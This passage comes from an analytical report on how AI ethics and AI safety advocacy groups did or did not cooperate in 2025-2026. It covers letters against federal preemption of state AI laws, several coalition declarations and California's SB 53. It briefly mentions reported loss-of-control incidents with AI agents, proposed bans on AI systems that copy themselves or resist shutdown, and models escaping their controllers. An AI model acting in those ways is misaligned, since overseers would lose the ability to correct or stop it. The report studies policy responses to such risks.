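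On 30 June, the day after the Blackburn–Cruz deal, more than 130 organisations sent the Senate a letter opposing the compromise. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, led it with Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Young People's Alliance. They argued that the new exceptions were nearly worthless, because a state law would qualify only if it placed no "undue" or "disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Many of the laws at stake deliberately burden AI. Their best example came from Blackburn's own state, where the ELVIS Act protects musicians against AI imitations.

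The 30 June letter had the most varied signatories of the four. They included the Future of Life Institute, a leading AI safety funder, and Data & Society, a leading AI ethics institute. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also signed, as did conservative groups such as the Center for Arizona Policy and the Institute for Family Studies. The letter was about children, artists and the drafting of the exceptions, none of which was the main concern of the Future of Life Institute or Data & Society. It did not mention algorithmic discrimination, biological weapons or loss of control.

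### The defence bill and the fourth letter

Republican leaders tried again in November. On the 17th, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were looking at adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI* that the form of the ban was still unclear. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025), the ban's supporters especially wanted to head off regulation in New York and California. California had already enacted SB 53, so the safety community had a law of its own to protect.

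Trump's public case for the ban was about fairness. "Some States are even trying to embed DEI ideology into AI models," he wrote in a post quoted in The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025), and he recalled the picture of a black George Washington that Vance had mocked in Paris. Trump was using the backlash against ethics researchers to justify a measure that could also have removed state rules about catastrophic risk.

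Demand Progress sent its second large letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), on 19 November with more than 250 signatories. It reuses most of the May text, including the passages on algorithmic discrimination and biological weapons. AI Now signed, as did DAIR, Data & Society, the Leadership Conference, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI, a newer group concerned with both immediate harms and existential threats. Three of the best-known safety groups did not sign: Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety.

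| Organisation | Demand Progress, 19 May | Leadership Conference, 12 June | Children's safety, 30 June | Demand Progress, 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI ethics** | | | | |
| AI Now Institute | – | – | – | Signed |
| Algorithmic Justice League | – | – | – | – |
| Data & Society | Signed | – | Signed | Signed |
| DAIR | Signed | – | – | Signed |
| **AI safety, or partly so** | | | | |
| Alliance for Secure AI | – | – | – | Signed |
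| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Signed | – | Signed | – |
| Center for AI Safety | – | – | – | – |
| Encode | Signed | – | Signed | Signed |
| Future of Life Institute | – | – | Signed | – |
| **Others** | | | | |
| ACLU | – | Signed | – | – |
| Common Sense Media | Signed | – | Signed | Signed |
| Leadership Conference | Signed | Signed | – | Signed |
| NAACP | – | Signed | Signed | – |

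AI Now and the Future of Life Institute, whose joint signature would have been the most telling, never signed the same letter. The closest case is the 30 June letter, which Data & Society and the Future of Life Institute both signed. Still, three of the leading ethics groups signed at least one letter with Encode in 2025, whereas none had joined safety groups in signing the 2024 letters on NIST funding or pending AI bills.

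Only four organisations signed all four letters: Demand Progress, the digital rights group Access Now, Economic Security Project Action and the progressive lobbying group P Street. They are intermediaries that belong to neither community. Ethics and safety groups mostly signed together on letters that others had organised, except for the 30 June letter, which two safety groups helped lead.

### What a signature is worth

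Signing one of these letters took very little effort. On 25 June Demand Progress sent the Senate an updated version of its May letter with an almost identical list of names. The lists are also untidy. The November list includes National Nurses United twice, once with its Californian affiliate and once alone. It also includes "Cornell University", though it seems unlikely that the university itself had taken a position on the defence bill. Other signatories included anti-nuclear groups and campaigns against particular data centres. A list of 250 names contains about 31,000 pairs of co-signatories, and few of those pairs can have a working relationship.

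Signatories also did not need to agree with every sentence. In May, Demand Progress described AI as a "nascent industry" with unpredictable risks. In June, the Leadership Conference wrote that it was "no longer a nascent industry", since companies were making billions. Each organisation signed the other's letter. The contradiction is trivial, but it suggests that busy policy directors do not read a letter closely when they already support its purpose. A phrase about biological weapons in a letter signed by DAIR is therefore weak evidence that DAIR wants Congress to spend its time on the subject.

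A missing signature, shown as a dash in the table, is harder to interpret and does not necessarily mean that a group refused to sign. Americans for Responsible Innovation did not sign in November, but it opposed the ban. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, MacKenzie described the measure as controversial and credited a coalition of parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders and unions with mobilising against it. The group may have preferred its own campaign, objected to a sentence in the letter or missed the request to sign. The ACLU signed only the civil rights letter of June, even though it had been willing to sign with the Center for AI Safety in 2024.

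Demand Progress publicised the November letter in *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), which named Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Friends of the Earth among the signatories. In May, its *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* had highlighted the same kinds of groups. Demand Progress did not present either letter as a reconciliation between AI ethics and AI safety. Teachers' and musicians' groups probably impressed lawmakers more than groups from either community would have.

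People can oppose the same bill for incompatible reasons. Haykel wrote that federal preemption was "not necessarily harmful" and might spare small companies the cost of following many different state laws. He objected because Congress offered nothing to replace the state laws it would remove. A civil rights group might object to any federal law that prevented its state from going further. Both could sign the same letter in good faith and then disagree once Congress offered a deal.

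Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era* that anxiety about AI was "creating solidarities that maybe didn't exist before". But she added, "It’s easy for all of us to agree on what we don’t want." Agreeing on what they did want was harder, and campaigners later tried to do so in the People's AI Action Plan and the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

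These letters are also poor evidence that the backlash brought anyone together. The signatories did not mention Vance's speech, the renamed institutes or the order against "woke AI" in any of them. Demand Progress even appealed to a White House memo on AI, arguing that the moratorium would undermine the administration's own efforts to protect the public. The signatories objected to the loss of state laws, which they would have had reason to resist under a friendlier president too.

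### Did the letters change the outcome?

The first letter had no visible effect. Three days after receiving it, the House passed the bill containing the moratorium by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who later demanded the moratorium's removal, said she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. If the letter had reached her, it might have changed the result.

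Republican opposition was decisive in the Senate. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so four of them could remove the provision by voting with every Democrat. Andrews counts four who had publicly opposed it from the start, including Blackburn. Her deal with Cruz left opponents one public commitment short of the four they needed. Her change of mind a day later is therefore the best place to look for the effect of any campaign.

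Some evidence favours the letter-writers. Encode AI (2025) reported that Blackburn shared an earlier children's safety letter on 28 June and wrote of the organisations behind it, "We must stand with them." She compromised with Cruz the next day, so the letter had reached her but had not settled her vote. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes what happened next. Late on Sunday, the legal research group LawAI published an analysis showing that the compromise might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday 30 June, and the letter of that date made the same case. Blackburn had changed her mind by that night.

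But she was also under pressure from people a Republican senator had far more reason to fear than DAIR or the Future of Life Institute. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly called her office that Monday. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, had written to congressional leaders against the ban with 16 other Republican governors. Axios reported that Republican and Democratic state attorneys general objected too. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption* describes a letter from 260 state lawmakers, of whom 130 were Republicans, 129 were Democrats and one was an independent.

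Both a supporter and an opponent of the moratorium attributed its defeat to concerns other than catastrophic risk from AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, called Republican hostility to big technology companies "the differentiating factor" in Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State*. Mowshowitz, who fears catastrophe from AI and wanted the moratorium to fail, wrote that the winning opposition had "essentially nothing to do with the things I worry most about". Transformer credited Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI with building the coalition against the moratorium, but thought the Senate would probably have passed a ban limited to laws on extreme risks.

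Discrimination against minorities does not seem to have moved the decisive votes either. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* lists the concerns of Blackburn, the pivotal senator, as children, creators and conservative groups. Her concern for conservative groups is closer to "bias" in Vance's sense than in the Leadership Conference's. After the vote, Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The two communities helped defeat the moratorium, but other people's concerns decided the vote. Of the four letters, the one on children's safety is the most likely to have mattered, because it answered Blackburn's own question on the day she was deciding.

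The November letter had the most signatures but was probably the least necessary. Most Senate bills require 60 votes, so Democrats could block a defence bill on their own. Senator Brian Schatz had already promised to do so, and on 20 November Ed Markey urged fellow Democrats to oppose the whole bill (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). Republican governors and lawmakers also objected again. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Nine days later Trump signed his order against state AI laws.

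### Narrower bans in 2026

The victories kept states free to regulate but did not save every law the signatories had defended. Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the Leadership Conference had named in its June letter, faced lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and from the Justice Department. The state rewrote it before any court ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had signed three of the four letters, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission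 had no power to override state laws.

In Congress, the risk to the coalition came from narrower proposals. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* had noted in December 2025 that opposition to a blanket ban without a strong federal alternative united child safety groups, Bannon, safety advocates and the left. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a more limited draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Demand Progress gathered more than 130 groups against the three-year ban, according to its *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*.

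The same two members' FRONTIER Act would divide the communities' interests more sharply. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of state laws on frontier AI. It would not affect general laws, protections for minors or rules for companies that use AI, such as employers that use it in hiring. An ethics group could therefore have kept much of what it wanted while a safety group lost most of its state programme, which is close to the case Transformer had bet the safety community would lose.

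No such trade had happened by early December 2026. On 19 November, Trahan proposed making the bill's preemption a floor, which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. The question goes to a House with a Democratic majority in January. Under a floor, neither community would have to give up its state laws to save the other's, though somebody would still have to decide which laws count as more protective.

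## Programmes and declarations: what each coalition asked for

After the moratorium's defeat, Amba Kak of AI Now said that everyone could easily agree on what they didn't want. Over the next fourteen months, campaigners published four texts setting out their demands. AI Now helped convene the People's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence that October and the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. The fourth text was a letter from safety and consumer groups to Senate leaders in September 2026. Of the three texts that organisations signed, the main ethics institutes joined only the People's AI Action Plan, and no major safety group joined it.

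### The People's AI Action Plan

Just before the White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, more than 90 organisations launched a rival plan. In a release on the AI Now Institute's website, they called it a "direct counter-weight" to Trump's "industry-backed" agenda. Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-director, later said in an interview that the institute had "co-convened" the group, which by then had over 100 members.

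The rival plan states aims and contains no draft laws. Its backers asked for stable jobs, working public institutions, safe online spaces for children, clean and affordable energy, and relief from technology monopolies. They left the "concrete pathways" to each organisation's own work on labour, climate, immigration or children's safety. Their most far-reaching demand was that teachers, workers, health care providers, parents and the communities most affected by AI should decide where people use it, "including the decision that some AI technologies are never used at all".

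All four leading ethics groups joined: AI Now, Data & Society, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League. The last of these had signed none of the letters on state laws. Civil rights organisations such as Color Of Change and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also joined, along with unions and climate groups. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode are not on the launch list, although Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation had signed a letter with DAIR and Data & Society two months earlier.

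The plan gave safety groups little reason to join the coalition. Its members complained of "unsafe AI technologies", but they meant tools already in use in schools, workplaces and hospitals. Cathy Kennedy, the president of National Nurses United, objected to companies using patients as "guinea pigs" for untested AI. The mission statement contains nothing about loss of control, weapons or frontier AI.

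Discrimination is less prominent in it than the list of members might suggest. The mission statement mentions "equality" once, and the accompanying background condemns violations of people's rights in immigration and policing, but neither uses the words "discrimination" or "bias". AI Now and its partners, also addressing a broad coalition, chose to talk mainly about corporate power and everyday needs.

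The coalition wrote the plan to answer a White House document, so it has a clearer connection to the Trump administration than any of the state-law letters. But the coalition opposed that document as a gift to the technology industry, and did not present its plan as a defence of ethics researchers. In AI Now Institute's *Trump’s AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist*, Kak predicted that officials would answer questions about jobs, air, water and children with "But what about China?" Public Citizen's *People’s AI Action Plan Launches to Provide Counter-Weight* quotes J.B. Branch, who works for the group on holding technology companies accountable. Branch called the administration's policy a "billion-dollar giveaway to Big Tech" and cited the 99 to 1 vote as proof that the public wanted rules.

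### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's next public appeal, the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, asks for a ban on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such a system safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported building it. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures by the evening of 22 October 2025, and there were 71,390 by July 2026.

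The statement goes further than the same institute's 2023 pause letter because it has no time limit, but it is narrower because it does not cover existing systems or most current research. A short preface lists the dangers, from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction. Several of these also concern the ethics community, but the preface presents them as possible effects of a machine that does not yet exist. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, who hoped that AI would help to "tackle inequality", whereas ethics researchers have mostly studied how AI makes it worse.

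The signatories Hardin names include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Prince Harry and Meghan. None of them speaks for the four leading ethics groups. The list shows whose support the Future of Life Institute wanted to advertise, but it is little evidence about ethics researchers in general, some of whom may well be among the other 71,000 signatories. In its newsletter, the institute asked who would have predicted that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, would sign the same letter. The institute was celebrating an alliance between Republicans and Democrats, and did not claim in the newsletter to have formed one with its critics in AI ethics.

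In 2023 the pause letter's most pointed critics were the *Stochastic Parrots* researchers. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* describes a later debate in which the critics were people close to the White House. Dean Ball, who had helped to write Trump's AI Action Plan, called the superintelligence statement counterproductive. He argued that nobody could enforce a ban on superintelligence without a global body, which would itself be dangerous. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called it a "Stop AI" letter. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that campaigners against child labour had not first needed to define "child" or "labor".

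Tegmark's reply also explains how such varied people could sign. Because the sentence specified no mechanism, a trade unionist and a national security official could both sign it without deciding who would enforce it or what they would give up in return. The institute's next text was much longer, so it required more choices.

### The meeting in New Orleans

In late January 2026, about 90 people came to a New Orleans hotel without knowing who else would be there. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reported that church leaders sat beside union officials, and that progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president met allies of Bannon. Tegmark had invited many of them himself, after a trial meeting in Manhattan.

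The organisers invited nobody from AI companies. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen corporate interests come to dominate other events. The companies' absence removed one of the ethics community's oldest objections to safety campaigns, that companies were steering them. Critics could make that objection to the 2023 extinction statement because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed it.

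The Future of Life Institute's draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes biographies of the participants, some of whom worked on discrimination. They include the ACLU's head of analytics, whose responsibilities cover its "technical algorithmic justice work", the director of EPIC's programme on AI and human rights, and Krystal Jackson of Black in AI Safety and Ethics. Another participant, Julia Senkfor of the American Security Foundation, had recently published a report on antisemitism in large language models. The report concerns bias against a group of people, but her organisation describes the issue in security terms, as part of a wider problem of "AI misalignment and manipulation".

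More safety groups attended. Besides the hosts, they included the Center for AI Safety, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, sent two people. No one from AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society or the Algorithmic Justice League appears in the biographies. The organisers may not have invited these groups, or the groups may have declined.

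### What the declaration contains

The institute released the text on 4 March 2026. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition wrote it in several workshops and finished it after the New Orleans meeting. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft it but could not attend. Nguyen reported that 94% of those present approved even the least popular principle.

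*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles under five headings. The part on human control is the safety community's programme. It repeats the demand for a ban on superintelligence and also calls for working off-switches, outside review before companies develop highly autonomous systems, and a ban on systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. The rest is much broader. The signatories oppose AI monopolies and government bailouts. They want tests of whether chatbots make users suicidal, a right for people to delete their data from training sets, liability for developers of defective systems, and criminal penalties for some executives.

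Many of these demands address criticisms that Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had made of the pause letter. Three years later, the Future of Life Institute helped to write the declaration, which has a heading on the concentration of power, a principle on data rights and another on labelling AI-generated content. Gebru and her co-authors had also wanted companies to be accountable for what their products do, and the declaration goes further by proposing criminal penalties for some executives. It does not cover exploited workers or oppression, which they had raised too.

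The institute's preamble even echoes Gebru's quarrel with longtermism, warning of "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Hardin that Silicon Valley and the federal government had a "transhumanist project" to replace people and families. Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, is the first item in the "TESCREAL" bundle of ideologies that Gebru and Émile Torres had attacked. But they tied it to eugenics, while Toscano was defending the family, and neither argument depends on the other.

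Discrimination and bias do not appear in the 33 principles. The word "race" is used only to mean a contest, as in "race to replace". A principle called "Liberty" protects freedom of speech, religious practice and association, but does not cover equal treatment. The draft on the meeting's website has no principle on discrimination either.

Some principles would still help someone whom an AI system had treated unfairly. Suppose a hiring program ranks women below equally qualified men. "Failure Transparency" would help a rejected applicant find out why the program had turned her down and who was responsible. "No Liability Shield" would stop the employer from blaming the software. But these protections apply only if unequal treatment counts as a harm or a defect, and the signatories did not address whether it does. The program's makers could meet all the declaration's demands on honesty, identity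 and human control by describing honestly what the program does, disclosing that it is a machine and letting managers overrule it, even if it still preferred men.

### Who signed the declaration, and who stayed away

More than 40 organisations backed the declaration at its release, according to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. By May 2026 its list of endorsers had more than 250 entries, some of them duplicates. They include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, a travel agent and a network searching for extraterrestrial intelligence. Anyone could endorse the declaration through its website, so ethics institutes could join after March without an invitation.

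None of the four leading ethics groups had joined by May. Their closest link to the declaration was Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, who had co-founded AI Now with Kate Crawford. She endorsed the declaration in her own name, as did the legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and Marc Rotenberg, a founder of EPIC who now runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

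One apparent exception is probably a coincidence of names. The declaration lists "AI for the People" among its organisations, and a group of that name had joined the People's AI Action Plan. Salzburg Global's *Mutale Nkonde* describes the well-known AI for the People as a non-profit that Nkonde founded to reduce algorithmic bias. Saphonia Foster, who endorsed the declaration for AI for the People, also gives her title as founder, so she most likely runs a different group.

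Several organisations, including the ACLU and EPIC, sent people to New Orleans but did not sign the declaration. Jackson signed as a research fellow at Berkeley rather than for Black in AI Safety and Ethics. Staff of the Center for AI Safety and Americans for Responsible Innovation also signed only as individuals, which suggests that an organisation's absence does not always mean it objected. Signatories did not have to agree with everything in the text. The Future of Life Institute's draft asks them to agree with the "spirit" of the principles, and the Project Liberty Institute attached a note saying that the passages on liability and competition needed more work. The ACLU could have signed with a similar note about discrimination.

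Tegmark told Dawn that this was "the first time that there is a very clear alternative presented" with such broad support. AI Now and its partners had presented an alternative, the People's AI Action Plan, eight months earlier. He had a point if breadth means bringing the left and right together, since that plan had few conservative supporters. But his remark also suggests that Tegmark, the safety community's best-known organiser, took little account of the ethics institutes' programme when he described the field.

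### The letter to Senate leaders

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems had begun to cause the kind of incident that safety researchers had predicted. On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cites several whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents. The signatories concluded that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

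They asked for three things in any federal law on AI: binding safety standards for advanced AI, set by the government instead of the companies; mandatory independent audits of models; and freedom for states to go further than the federal rules. The last demand, which ethics and safety groups had both fought for in 2025, would protect a state's discrimination law as well as its frontier AI law. However, the letter justified it as a response to the dangers of fast-moving AI and did not mention civil rights.

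The Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety's action fund signed, though none had signed Demand Progress's large letter on state laws the previous November. Most of the other signatories were consumer, children's or good-government groups, such as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Knowledge and Common Cause. The Institute for Family Studies also signed. No civil rights organisation or ethics institute is on the list.

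The consumer groups' signatures are significant because of the letter's wording. In 2024, Data & Society and 20 other groups dismissed much of the evidence on existential risk as speculative. In May 2025, Demand Progress wrote about biological weapons and cyberattacks but left out loss of control. Sixteen months later, its lobbying arm signed a letter that complains of "loss-of-control incidents" and treats extinction as plausible. The signatories gave the behaviour of AI systems that summer as their reason and did not mention the government's hostility to safety work.

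### Why discrimination is missing

The omissions in the shorter texts are easy to explain. The Statement on Superintelligence is about a particular kind of machine, so a sentence on biased hiring software would have been out of place. The Senate letter is about frontier AI, though it acknowledges that other measures deserve attention, such as whistleblower protections and rules on children's chatbots. It could have included civil rights among them, but since it gives only two examples, the omission is weak evidence of a bargain with conservatives.

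The declaration's omission of discrimination is harder to explain this way. The declaration was meant to cover what AI does to people generally, from family life to the duties of an AI lawyer. It includes two separate principles on human control and one on children's "Right to Grow", so lack of space can't be the reason.

The organisers may have left out a principle on algorithmic discrimination to win conservative support. They had worked hard to get Bannon, evangelical leaders and the Heritage Foundation into the same project as the teachers' union. By then Trump had condemned DEI in an order on AI and used it again to justify blocking state laws, so such a principle might have sounded to some participants like the other party's programme. The Future of Life Institute also cared about support across parties. Its *New Poll* (2026) tested the ideas on 1,004 likely voters between the meeting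 and the release, and Nguyen reported that even the least popular, on monopolies, won 69%.

Other facts fit this explanation less well. The declaration also omits policing, immigration, and the energy and water that data centres use, which the People's AI Action Plan had emphasised. A wish to please conservatives would not explain the omission of data centres, because opposition to them crosses party lines. The declaration also keeps principles that free-market conservatives usually dislike, such as criminal penalties for executives. And if equity was dropped to win over the Heritage Foundation, it didn't work, because the foundation is not on the list either. All this suggests that the authors were thinking more about machines replacing people than about how institutions use them on people.

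The organisers told Nguyen why they had kept companies out, but her report does not explain the absence of discrimination as a topic. The most suggestive remark is one that Javorsky kept hearing from participants: "We will not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues" unless they got AI right. She did not say which issues they meant. If discrimination was among them, the participants were reversing the distraction argument by saying that older disputes about equality had to wait until AI was under control. Margaret Mitchell had taken the opposite view in 2023, when she called ignoring present harms a privilege.

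The way the coalition approved its text may explain the omission better than any plan. When a principle needs support from nearly all participants, and they include both the ACLU and Bannon's show War Room, a contested subject can drop out without anyone proposing to cut it. The 94% figure covers only the principles that were adopted, so others may have had less support and been dropped. If so, the conservatives' presence did affect the text, but the organisers need not have traded equity for their signatures. This explanation is a guess, and a rejected draft or a participant's account of the drafting could prove it wrong.

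Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Nguyen that the US government had been the only body able to control AI companies and was now backing them, so the institute turned to the public instead. Few other organisers cited the change of government as a reason for seeking new allies. The allies he found were mostly unions, churches and conservative commentators.

### The groups that signed nearly everything

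Four organisations joined the People's AI Action Plan, the declaration and the Senate letter: Public Citizen, Demand Progress, the Economic Security Project and the Tech Oversight Project. This count treats sister organisations, such as Demand Progress Action, as part of their parents. The table compares the four with the leading groups in each community.

| Organisation | People's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Letter to Senate leaders, September 2026 |
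|---|---|---|---|
| **AI ethics** | | | |
| AI Now Institute | Signed | – | – |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Signed | – | – |
| Data & Society | Signed | – | – |
| DAIR | Signed | – | – |
| **AI safety, or partly so** | | | |
| Alliance for Secure AI | – | Signed | Signed |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | – | Staff only | Signed |
| Center for AI Safety | – | Staff only | Signed |
| Encode | – | Signed | Signed |
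| Future of Life Institute | – | Signed | Signed |
| **Others** | | | |
| American Federation of Teachers | Signed | Signed | – |
| Demand Progress | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Economic Security Project | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| EPIC | Signed | – | – |
| Institute for Family Studies | – | Signed | Signed |
| Public Citizen | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| TechEquity | Signed | Signed | – |
| Tech Oversight Project | Signed | Signed | Signed |

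Demand Progress and the Economic Security Project had also signed all four of the 2025 letters on state laws. The campaigning group Ekō joined the People's AI Action Plan, then ran its own petition for the ban on superintelligence. Its petition supplied 5,000 of the statement's signatures. Ekō's executive director went to New Orleans and endorsed the declaration.

These groups can sign so much because every coalition addresses corporate power. A consumer group that wants to hold companies liable can support AI Now's complaint about monopolies and the safety community's demand for binding standards without changing its own programme. Weingarten also saw a tactical benefit. She told Nguyen that her union alone could apply only so much political pressure over children's safety, but that alliances with religious groups and politicians from the other party would make lawmakers nervous.

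Demand Progress belongs to neither the AI ethics nor the AI safety community. In the New Orleans material, the biography of its AI adviser, Colin McGlynn, says the organisation believes everyone worried about AI is on the same side, whatever their reason. The biography calls the tensions between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" "counterproductive for both sides". This is as direct an appeal for a truce as either community received in these years.

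Such coalitions are not always stable. Humans First, which had signed the declaration, held a cross-party meeting in March and a month later became a group of "grassroots conservatives", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. The four organisations that signed all three texts have been more consistent. By September 2026 they had put their names to the safety community's claim about existential risk, but had not persuaded its leading groups to sign a joint programme that mentions discrimination.

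## Lobbying records: whether each side worked for the other's laws

In September 2025 California's legislature was considering two major AI bills. SB 53, the safety community's bill, would require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. AB 1018, the ethics community's bill, targeted discrimination by the software that employers, landlords and hospitals use to make decisions about people. Official lists of each bill's supporters, compiled three days apart, show that unions and a few consumer and privacy groups backed both bills, but no AI safety group backed AB 1018.

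Before a hearing or vote on a bill, legislative staff in California write an analysis that ends with a list of the organisations that have filed a position. Getting onto the list takes little more than a letter. Sponsoring a bill takes far more work, because in California a sponsor is the outside group that proposes the bill, often helps draft it, and lobbies for it until the session ends.

The lists are imperfect. CalMatters (2025) named the California Nurses Association among AB 1018's backers, but the official list omits it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) includes Encode three times under three names and warns that some groups might not have updated their positions since the previous week's amendments.

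### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's main frontier AI bills. SB 1047, from 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to undergo outside audits, and would have forbidden them to release any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The much weaker SB 53 followed in 2025.

In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* listed 39 supporters of the bill. Most were safety research groups, start-ups and investors. The only union was the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), and the closest to a civil rights group was the Latino Community Foundation, a grantmaker. Two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, said they would support the bill if Wiener amended it. The co-sponsors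 were the Center for AI Safety's action fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, an economic-justice group.

Fifteen months later, SB 53 had 54 supporters, counting Encode once. Only about ten had also backed SB 1047. The state labour federation and an iron workers' council joined SEIU, raising the number of unions from one to three. TechEquity, which works on technology's effects on workers and renters, also joined, and Oakland Privacy now supported the bill without conditions. The largest new group was about ten organisations concerned with children, parents or young people, such as Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction.

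The civil rights and ethics communities did not join in greater numbers. The ACLU, the NAACP, AI Now, Data & Society, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League are on neither list. The Center for AI Safety's action fund, a co-sponsor in 2024, is also missing from the 2025 list, though it is very unlikely to have turned against regulating frontier AI.

The growth in labour support is also hard to attribute to the backlash. The 2024 list dates from June, so it misses any group that began supporting SB 1047 later that summer. The two bills also had very different requirements. By September 2025, SB 53 required no independent audits and no means of shutting a model down, and its maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported it, writing that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. A union that had worried about the cost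 or reach of SB 1047 could support SB 53 without having changed its mind about AI safety.

SB 53 also offered its new supporters things they wanted for their own reasons. It protected employees who reported dangers at AI companies, which helps explain why the Signals Network, a group that assists whistleblowers, backed it. It also set up a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster, with three seats for labour organisations and a preference for placing the cluster at the University of California, another supporter. SB 1047 had also proposed a public cluster, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) notes, so the cluster cannot account for the increase in support. But it shows that groups could support SB 53 without agreeing about catastrophic risk. The committee quotes only one supporter's letter, Anthropic's, so it does not give the unions' reasons in their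 own words.

### Who backed the discrimination bill

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk left out nearly everything the ethics community studies, such as a hiring program that unfairly turns away thousands of women. It covered incidents in which a frontier model contributed to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, by helping to make weapons, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or escaping its controllers.

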